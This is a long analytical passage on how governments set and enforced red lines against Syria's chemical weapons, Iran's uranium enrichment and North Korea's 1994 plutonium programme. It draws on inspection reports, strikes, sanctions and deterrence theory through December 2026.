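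A joint UN and OPCW team that the Security Council set up in 2015 to identify those responsible reached similar conclusions about individual cases. It blamed the government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Security Council was supposed to respond under Resolution 2118, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November.

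In June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own power to assign blame, by a majority vote that no state could veto. Its team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, and chlorine at Saraqib and Douma in 2018. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. According to the OPCW, Syria completed none of the required steps. In April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta, the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the Convention, the heaviest penalty they imposed on it.

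### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

The military response that Obama had prepared came under his successor. On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, President Trump ordered two destroyers to fire 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the air base where American intelligence said the attacking plane had taken off. The missiles hit aircraft, hangars and fuel stores. American planners warned the Russians, who had people on the base, and avoided a building where they thought sarin might be stored, for fear of releasing it. The Pentagon said the strike had destroyed or damaged about a fifth of Syria's working aircraft. Planes were flying from Shayrat again within about a day.

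The OPCW has not confirmed any sarin attack since then, so the strike may have deterred further use of sarin. Chlorine attacks continued. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, killing 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites: 76 at a research centre in Barzah, on the edge of Damascus, and 29 at a storage site and a bunker west of Homs. Trump said the allies were prepared to keep up the response until Syria stopped using chemical weapons.

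They did not strike again, and chemical attacks almost ceased. The United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack, in Latakia province in May 2019, but did not respond with force. The missiles may not explain the decline, because the government soon had much less reason to use gas. Within a day of the gas attack, before the strikes, the rebels in Douma had agreed to surrender the town, and over the next few months the government recaptured most of the other areas where it had been using chlorine. The strikes also did not target the helicopters that had dropped most of the chlorine, though Schneider and Lütkefend thought these would have been a better target.

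Assad learned different things about the limit from the two strikes. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a review of a book on the case, Quillen (2026) notes that repeated chlorine attacks had brought so little reaction that Assad had to guess where the red line was. Until Douma, only sarin attacks had carried a serious risk of missile strikes. In practice, a limit on chlorine attacks that killed dozens of people at once therefore appeared four years after the first chlorine attacks, when Assad had already used the gas to help take Douma.

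### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors in. Their findings help in judging the 2013 deal, because for a decade nobody outside Assad's government could say how much of its chemical weapons programme it had kept. The OPCW had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that it still could not call the declaration accurate and complete. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the inspectors now had information about more than 100 others.

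On their first visits, the inspectors found documents and contaminated barrels. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In January 2026, Syria's army began investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. In March, security threats forced the inspectors to leave the country. They returned in the spring, and in May a team visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the coast found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment.

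Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Britain's delegate saw the discovery as further proof that Assad had set out to deceive the inspectors. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and said the findings needed careful checking.

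In June the new government formally declared another production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions, according to the Security Council briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's suspended rights in July, and in August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The American delegate told the same meeting that the bombs were empty M4000s, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun. Empty bombs built to carry sarin count as chemical weapons under the Convention, so Assad's government had broken its promise, but the bombs do not show that it had kept a large stock of sarin to fill them.

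The search was still going on in late November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, quotes the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, on another find, early that month, of equipment apparently used to make or deliver chemical weapons. She called the destruction of the bombs the first OPCW-verified destruction in Syria since 2014. Two days after that report, the same news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, also verified by the OPCW (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

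This access came from a change of government rather than pressure on the old one. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* argues that the new authorities cooperate because they want sanctions lifted and normal relations restored, "and not because outside enforcement finally worked". The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that the authorities also have 18 suspects in custody, including several former major generals.

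### Was the outcome of 2013 a success?

*Red Line Revisited* (Singh, 2016) recounts that Obama told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg he was "very proud" of the decision not to strike, and that his officials argued the threat of force had opened the way to a diplomatic solution. On this view, the threat achieved more than a strike could have. The strike under discussion would have lasted a few days and would have had to leave most of the chemicals alone, since bombing a store of nerve agent can spread it to people nearby. The diplomatic deal removed 1,300 tonnes without killing anyone. The removal came just in time, because Islamic State overran large parts of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014 and could have captured whatever was stored there.

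The later strikes support this argument. Shayrat was back in use within about a day, and neither the 2017 nor the 2018 attack gave inspectors anything to count and destroy. The April 2017 strike did not end chemical warfare in Syria, which is a reason to doubt that a few days of bombing in September 2013 would have.

Critics reply that Obama gave up the threat in exchange for a promise that Assad broke. Phil Gordon, who had advised Obama on the Middle East, thought the United States should have struck. Obama's stated purpose in 2012 was to prevent chemical warfare, but about 300 more chemical attacks followed the deal. Assad kept enough sarin, or the means to make enough, to kill people in 2017, and the munitions found in 2026 show that the hidden weapons amounted to more than a few forgotten shells.

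Critics also argue that the deal strengthened Assad. An analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank, describes the result as "a brilliant victory for Assad". He became a partner the United States needed until the last container had left, and he controlled how fast the containers moved. In this account, the Russian offer rescued Obama, who had never wanted the strike and was about to see Congress reject it. Other critics make the separate and much-disputed claim that the retreat weakened American threats elsewhere.

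Much of this disagreement comes from judging one episode by two aims. The threat failed to deter chemical attacks before or after Ghouta, but it helped compel Assad to give up most of a large stockpile. *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (Bowen, Knopf and Moran, 2020) calls the latter a partial success. The defenders have the stronger case on September 2013, because the alternative was a small strike that was unlikely to remove the weapons. Their case is much weaker for the years that followed. The United States could still have decided under the deal how it would respond to the next attack, but it had no response ready when chlorine fell on Talmenes and Sarmin.

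### Threats without assurances

The Syrian case fits poorly with the usual theory of threats, which holds that compellence is harder than deterrence, partly because everyone can see a leader back down. In Syria "exactly the opposite happened", Jeffrey Knopf told his university, Middlebury, calling it "a nice little academic mystery". He and his co-authors, Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran of King's College London, tried to explain it in their 2020 article and a 2025 book.

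They criticize a formula they call "resolve plus bombs", which holds that a threat will work if the leader making it looks determined enough and backs it up with an occasional air strike. They think the formula ignores the motives of the leader being threatened. Assad cared above all about staying in power. When rebels were close to Damascus, he feared them more than he feared a few days of American missiles, so making the missiles more certain would not have changed his choice. To deter him, the United States would have had to threaten his hold on power, which Obama was unwilling to do, partly because he feared that Islamic extremists would take over.

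Obama also did not offer Assad safety in return for restraint. He had been calling for Assad to step down since August 2011, so Assad could expect the United States to work for his removal whether or not he used gas. Assad had also watched NATO help to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya eight years after Gaddafi gave up his own weapons programmes. The case is an especially strong example of Schelling's point that a threat needs a believable promise to hold back if the target complies. Washington couldn't provide that promise, but Russia did in September 2013. With Russian backing, Assad could hand over his declared chemical weapons and still expect to survive.

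The timing fits this explanation better than one based on resolve alone. Assad accepted the deal after the Commons had voted against a strike, while Congress was turning against one and Kerry was calling it tiny. If only the threat's credibility had mattered, he should have held out then. The threat still mattered, since there would have been little to bargain over without it, and neither Damascus nor Moscow could be sure that Obama would obey a congressional vote he had described as optional. Assad also gave up less than it appeared, because he could keep his chlorine and hide some of his other chemicals.

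More assurance is not always better. In the spring of 2017 the Trump administration said publicly that removing Assad was no longer its priority, and the attack on Khan Shaykhun followed within days. The three authors think Trump may have reassured Assad too much. Quillen, who admires the book, objects that if an attack can follow from too little assurance or too much, and from weak credibility or strong motives, the theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards but is of little help to a government beforehand.

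His other objection is that if Assad used gas when he felt most threatened, he should have used it in December 2024, when his enemies were closing in on the capital, but he did not. Moran, Bowen and Knopf doubt that deterrence explains this, since the United States was making no such threat at the time. They point instead to the speed of the collapse. The rebel offensive lasted less than two weeks and much of the army stopped fighting, so Assad may have had no one left to carry out an order to use gas. Quillen finds it puzzling that Assad does not seem to have even tried. Documents and former officers now held by the new government may eventually settle whether he gave the order.

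## Iran: numerical limits passed one step at a time

Governments gave Iran exact limits on its uranium, in percentages and kilograms that inspectors could measure, whereas nobody had said how much gas was too much in Syria. Iran passed most of its limits one step at a time, and for fifteen years governments usually responded with sanctions, sabotage or a statement of concern. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026, though Iran had not announced a new enrichment level before either attack.

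### Who drew which line

The oldest demand was that Iran not enrich uranium at all. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The following year the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, called on Iran to suspend the work, and Iran largely did so under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany. Iran resumed the work early in 2006, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent, a level suitable for ordinary reactor fuel. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop, and in December it imposed sanctions. These measures were an attempt at compellence, since Iran had already started enriching, and they did not stop it.

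The United States threatened force only over a much later step, building a nuclear weapon. In January 2012 Panetta gave the American red line as "do not develop a nuclear weapon", and in March Obama said he would not hesitate to use force to prevent Iran from getting one. Presidents Trump and Biden also promised that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. The United States never declared enrichment to 20 or 60 percent itself a trigger for force, so Iran was not calling an American bluff when it reached those levels. In May 2025 Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, revived the oldest demand by calling any enrichment a red line, but by then Iran had been enriching to 60 percent for four years.

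The red line Netanyahu set in September 2012 was a quantity of uranium enriched to 20 percent, enough to make one weapon after further enrichment. He gave no figure in kilograms, but analysts generally put it at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. He drew the line on a cartoon of a bomb, at a mark labelled 90 percent. The label referred to Iran's progress towards a bomb, though many viewers took it for an enrichment level.

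The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) set the most exact limits. For fifteen years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

Russia or China could have vetoed any new UN sanctions on Iran, so the deal included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the old ones without their consent. Any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This power would expire in October 2025.

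### Why the percentages mislead

Uranium at 60 percent sounds about two-thirds of the way to 90 percent. In terms of the work involved, it is almost there.

About seven of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. At 5 percent, those seven atoms sit among 140 in total, so the plant has already removed 860. At 20 percent they sit among 35, at 60 percent among about 12, and at 90 percent among about 8. Going from 60 to 90 percent therefore requires removing only about four more of the original thousand atoms.

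Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in feed and turns it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. The work is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The total uranium mass and the uranium-235 mass must each balance.

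Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to enrich it to 90 percent. If the feed is 0.711 percent and the tails always contain 0.3 percent, one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 193 units of work. Making that kilogram from 20 percent uranium requires 4.55 kilograms, which take 38.3 units each to produce, or 174 in all.

The table gives the same calculation for one bomb's worth of material, using the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The last column assumes a plant that can do 5,000 units of work a year.

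| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Time left to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 13 months |
| 3.67 percent | 740 kg | 64% | 20 weeks |
| 5 percent | 530 kg | 71% | 16 weeks |
| 20 percent | 126 kg | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 98% | 9 days |

The cartoon bomb that Netanyahu showed the UN in 2012 was marked at 70 percent for the first stage of enrichment and 90 percent for the second. Those figures match the shares of the work toward weapons-grade uranium that are done when enrichment reaches 5 percent and 20 percent.

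The last column is a rough breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It leaves out the days or weeks needed to rearrange the centrifuges and the months or more needed to turn the material into a working weapon. A state in a hurry would also leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which reduces the enrichment work but uses more uranium feed.

Breakout time depends on the level of enrichment, the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges, so a limit on only one of these can't control it. The 2015 deal limited all three. It left Iran about 5,000 working centrifuges of an old type, which could do about 5,000 separative work units a year. It also capped the stock at 203 kilograms of enriched uranium, when a bomb needed 740. If Iran had used up that stock and then switched to natural uranium, it would have needed about eleven months to make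 enough for a bomb by this calculation, close to the year that the Obama administration claimed.

Ten years later, Iran had far more enrichment capacity and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that its breakout time was probably less than one week. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors visited the main sites more than once a month, but a red line at 90 percent enrichment might still have left only days to respond.

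### Each step and the response to it

Most of the early responses were economic or diplomatic, and few of them answered the particular step Iran had just taken.

| Date | What Iran did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Began enriching to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran | New UN sanctions in June; European oil embargo in 2012 |
| July 2019 | Passed the deal's 300 kg cap, then its 3.67 percent cap | Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not use snapback |
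| January 2021 | Returned to 20 percent, at the underground Fordow plant | European protests; the new Biden administration sought talks |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel | Statements of concern; talks continued in Vienna |
| January 2023 | Inspectors found particles at 83.7 percent at Fordow | The IAEA asked for an explanation; no penalty |
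| May 2024 | Held about 142 kg at 60 percent | Non-binding censure by the IAEA Board in June, over a different matter |
| June 2025 | Held an estimated 440.9 kg at 60 percent | Israel attacked on the date of the estimate, before anyone had published it |

The sanctions of 2010 to 2012 were the strongest response before the bombing. They cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, but they were imposed over the whole nuclear programme and did not bring enrichment back below 20 percent for almost four years.

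The table leaves out a period when the limits held. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates Iran's step-by-step withdrawal from its commitments to 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump took the United States out of the deal. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia before sanctions were lifted, and the agency's regular reports then found it within both uranium caps for more than three years, including the year after the American withdrawal. Unlike Netanyahu's line, the caps offered Iran sanctions relief in return for staying within them. Iran lost most of that relief when the United States brought back its sanctions, and it kept to the caps for only a few months longer.

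Salami slicing fits what came next, since each step was small and Iran usually announced it in advance. But Iran was also making threats of its own. It called its steps reversible, spaced the early ones sixty days apart, and said it would undo them if sanctions relief returned. Later steps followed specific harms to Iran. Parliament ordered the return to 20 percent enrichment after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020. Western governments thought Iran was eroding a limit, while Tehran thought it was putting pressure on governments that had broken their side of the deal. A bigger threat from Washington would not have settled that dispute without some offer on sanctions.

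Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew quickly after it stopped observing the caps. Punja, in *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges*, reported an estimate of 3,241 kilograms in the spring of 2021, sixteen times the deal's limit. By June 2025 the total was 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly fifty times the limit.

Snapback had been designed for this situation, and Russia and China couldn't veto it, but the parties that could use it didn't want to. When the Trump administration tried in August 2020, nearly every other member of the Security Council said the United States had given up the right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had the right, but they hoped to save the deal and expected snapback to end it. Iran had also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they went ahead.

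The 83.7 percent particles found in 2023 show that even a measured threshold can be hard to apply. Centrifuges don't enrich uranium perfectly uniformly, and Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations when it changed the setup of its machines. The inspectors found no stock at that level, and by May they had no further questions. If governments had declared a red line at 80 percent, they would have had to decide whether a few particles had crossed it.

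By 2024 the formal complaints were mostly about issues other than enrichment. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that the Board voted 20 to 2, with 12 abstentions, to censure Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Russia and China voted against. Iran responded by installing more centrifuges.

### The line Iran stayed behind

Netanyahu's line held better than the others, at least at first. By November 2013 Iran had made about 410 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, far more than the 240 or so that his line implied. But only about 196 kilograms remained as gas, because Iran had turned most of the rest into oxide for reactor fuel. It could have turned the oxide back into gas, but that would have taken time, and inspectors would probably have noticed. The stock of gas rose slowly through the year, from 167 kilograms in February to 186 in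 August, and never reached the line.

This looks deliberate, and the threat was part of the reason. How much it mattered is uncertain, because Iran had begun the conversion before Netanyahu's speech and had a reactor that used the fuel. Sanctions were also hurting Iran badly by then, and in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get them lifted. That November, Iran agreed in an interim deal to stop enriching above 5 percent and to dilute or convert what it still had at 20 percent.

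Iran respected the line but got around it by installing more centrifuges. The number installed rose from under 12,000 in the summer of 2012 to about 19,000 in late 2013. This shortened the breakout time from any given stock, so Iran got closer to a bomb without crossing the line. The episode was therefore a partial success for Netanyahu.

The line also fell out of use. Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium passed the same quantity early in 2022, while Netanyahu was out of office, and Israel did not attack. By then Iran was enriching to 60 percent, and the Israeli government had not published a new figure. In June 2025 Iran held enough 60 percent uranium for about ten bombs if enriched further, and no government had said publicly how many bombs' worth would be too much.

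### What set off the forceful responses

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check its nuclear material. The finding, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), rests on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over "undeclared nuclear material and activities" at several places. Western governments said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2025) that these questions had been open for more than six years. The finding did not depend on an enrichment level, because neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreement sets a maximum.

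Iran responded the same day by telling the IAEA that it would put more powerful centrifuges into Fordow and set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect the new plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the inspectors never got there.

Israel kept up its attacks until 24 June, and on 22 June American aircraft and a submarine struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel began bombing the day after the Board's vote, but Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations the previous November, which suggests that the vote was not the trigger. He also said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

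Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent probably mattered more than any single event. It grew from about 275 kilograms in February 2025 to 409 in May, which made the breakout time very short and gave Iran material for several bombs at once. Israel also had an unusual opportunity to attack, because it had destroyed much of Iran's air defence the year before and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran counted on to retaliate. Nobody had declared either the stock's growth or this opportunity to be a threshold.

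The closest thing to a declared trigger was the sixty-day deadline Trump gave Iran in the spring to make a deal. His negotiators were demanding an end to enrichment. After the first Israeli strikes, he pointed out that it was day 61. But an Iranian official could reasonably have doubted that the deadline was real, because the two governments had planned another round of talks for 15 June.

Britain, France and Germany started snapback when they did, on 28 August 2025, because they would lose the power to use it seven weeks later. They had offered to extend that deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not do enough to satisfy them. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes in the Security Council, and six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September. These resolutions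 again order Iran to stop all enrichment, as the Council first did in 2006. Iran calls the procedure void, and Russia and China also reject it.

Iran first broke the deal's uranium caps in July 2019, but the three governments did not trigger snapback until six years later. The approaching expiry prompted them to act when the crossings had not, because further delay would have meant losing the option.

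The war of 2026 is the hardest to trace to a trigger. American and Iranian negotiators met on 17 and 26 February. PBS reported that the second round ended without a deal but that the mediator spoke of progress. The IAEA's report of 27 February noted that technical talks would follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked the next day, hitting Tehran and other cities as well as nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany stressed in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had not taken part.

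Inspectors had not measured Iran's enriched uranium for eight months, so a new IAEA reading cannot have set off this attack. Fear of what Iran might be doing out of sight may have prompted it instead. The agency had told Iran on 6 February that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The two governments also had aims beyond the nuclear programme, and in January Trump had threatened to intervene over the killing of Iranian protesters.

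### The stockpile, inspections and talks in December 2026

The last reliable figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is still the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that before the bombing. Since then the agency has been unable to establish the stock's size, form or location. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports that the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said again in November 2026 that he did not know where the material was. He also said that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

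The agency knows even less about the fourth enrichment plant, IFEP. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's mid-November admission that it "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The same IAEA report mentions vehicles at the tunnel entrance, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency is worried about Iran moving uranium to the area of the plant. If the plant has working centrifuges, a small number would be enough to enrich the 60 percent stock to weapons grade, since 98 percent of the work is already done.

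Inspections shrank in two stages. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, but in September it agreed in Cairo to a procedure for inspectors to return. Iran cancelled that agreement in November, when the Board demanded fuller reports, though some visits continued. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities and twelve of the thirteen other declared facilities. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction. The war then stopped these visits. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which does not enrich uranium.

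Iran blames the attacks for all of this. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board in November that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. The United States and its European allies reply that there has long been no technical obstacle to inspections. Both sides are partly right, because the bombing ended the inspections in June 2025 and Iran has chosen not to restore them. An obvious reason for that choice is that an inspector's report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it again.

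Iran had cut back inspections before it was bombed. In February 2021 it ended the wider access it had granted under the 2015 deal, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment. The agency permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. But inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants and measure the uranium, and they were at Fordow three days before the first Israeli strike. The strikes destroyed most of the known centrifuges and ended the measurements that any numerical limit depends on. A new cap of 300 kilograms, for example, would mean little until someone had found the uranium Iran already has.

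The Board reported Iran's breach to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Its rules required the report, but it had put this off at successive meetings to give Iran more time, according to the resolution's sponsors in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called new penalties unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

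Talks between the United States and Iran have stalled. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials said it called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Dilution would reverse the enrichment, and inspectors could verify it if Iran let them see the material. The two sides missed their 17 August deadline for agreeing the details.

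On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said the enriched uranium will not leave the country. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, remained closed and Iran would break the American blockade.

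### Was this enforcement?

The June 2025 strikes can be seen as enforcement. Before them, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three enrichment plants. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an American institute's judgement that the strikes left those plants with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output. Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so the line that American presidents drew has held. Israeli and American leaders had also warned since at least 2012 that they would use force if they had to, and in 2025 American negotiators told Iran to give up enrichment and gave it a deadline. On this view, Iran kept advancing because it misjudged how much its enemies would tolerate.

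But neither government had said which act would bring an attack. The American red line was a nuclear weapon, and American intelligence did not think Iran was building one. Iran had plainly broken the limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, but the threatened penalty for that was sanctions, and the United States had abandoned the agreement that set those limits. The strikes are better described as preventive war, since they targeted a growing capability at a favourable moment. On the day of the first strikes, Grossi also reminded the IAEA Board that the agency's member states had called any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter.

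The attacks also gave Iranian leaders less reason to think that negotiating, or stopping at some limit, will keep them safe, and a threat needs that assurance to work. Israel struck in June 2025, two days before talks between Iran and the United States were due. Israel and the United States both struck in February 2026, with talks due the following week. Araghchi's main demand in December was for conditions that would prevent another attack.

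A useful test is whether Iran knew in advance of something it could do to avoid each response. Snapback passes most clearly, because the deal provided for it and the three European governments had named their conditions for delaying it. The strikes of June 2025 pass only in part. Iran knew that Washington wanted it to stop enriching within sixty days, but it isn't clear that Israel would have called off its attack if Iran had agreed, or that Washington meant the deadline to be final. It is hard to name anything Iran could have counted on to prevent the war of 2026. The most obvious step would have been to dilute the 60 percent stock in front of inspectors, but the two governments were still negotiating over the stock when the bombing began.

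## North Korea: milestones that became harder to answer once passed

Israel and the United States attacked Iran before it had a nuclear weapon, but nobody has attacked North Korea, which has tested six nuclear devices. Much of the difference comes from the harm North Korea could already inflict by the time anyone considered punishing it. Each milestone it passed gave it a new way to hurt whoever responded to the next one, and each time the United States drew its next red line at a later milestone. The exception came at the start, in 1994, when the United States combined a threat with an offer and stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years.

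### The threat and the offer of 1994

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To use it in bombs, a state must chemically separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. In March 1993, after the IAEA caught North Korea doing undeclared plutonium work, the country announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal that June, just before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994, the fuel in a small North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs.

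The United States drew two lines that spring, and North Korea crossed the first. Defense Secretary William Perry warned that Washington would seek UN sanctions if North Korea unloaded the reactor without inspectors present. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*, North Korea began unloading it on 14 May anyway, and the Clinton administration at first responded by offering more talks.

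The line that held was the next step, moving the fuel to the reprocessing plant. President Clinton warned North Korea that this would cross a "red line", the journalist Fred Kaplan reported in Washington Monthly in 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017) recounts that the Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the Yongbyon site with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters. Clinton also pressed the Security Council to consider sanctions. His generals planned to send 50,000 more troops and more than 400 combat aircraft to South Korea, where 37,000 troops were already stationed, and he sent an advance team of 250 soldiers to prepare for them.

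American officials were confident that a strike would work. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, says in Frontline's *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal* that it would have entombed the plutonium without spreading radiation downwind. But officials worried about how North Korea would respond. It had thousands of artillery pieces aimed at Seoul and about a million soldiers near the border. Carter expected to win the resulting war within weeks, but he thought it would kill many tens of thousands of people. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* gives a Pentagon estimate of up to a million military and civilian casualties. South Korea's defence minister had told Perry in April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014).

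Perry therefore set the strike plan aside without rejecting it, and put sanctions first. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war and turn Seoul into a sea of flames. Perry told Frontline in a 2003 interview (*William Perry*) that the United States was willing to risk war but not to start one. The reinforcements fitted that position. They would have reduced casualties if North Korea invaded, and they made sanctions a more serious threat by showing that Washington was preparing for the war North Korea said sanctions would bring.

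Perry was briefing Clinton on the troop options in June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter had been talking to North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who was prepared to stop the programme at Yongbyon if the United States provided a different kind of reactor. Kaplan writes that Clinton had approved the trip to let Kim back down without seeming to yield to pressure, but Carter went well beyond his instructions and announced the terms live on CNN.

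### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. Its text (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994) puts the easiest steps first and both sides' largest concessions later.

North Korea had one month to freeze its reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring. It would store the spent fuel safely, and the two governments would find a way to dispose of it without reprocessing in North Korea. The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, it would supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium work until much of the reactor project was complete, and did not have to finish dismantling its own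 plants until all of it was complete. The United States also promised to ease trade restrictions, move towards normal relations and give formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

The freeze lasted until December 2002. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal for the United States, told Frontline that both sides carried out its "hard" parts, the plant freeze on North Korea's side and the oil and reactor project on the American side. The reactors fell far behind schedule, though. The political parts went badly. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many called the deal appeasement. Perry thought Congress would never have accepted a peace agreement or diplomatic relations.

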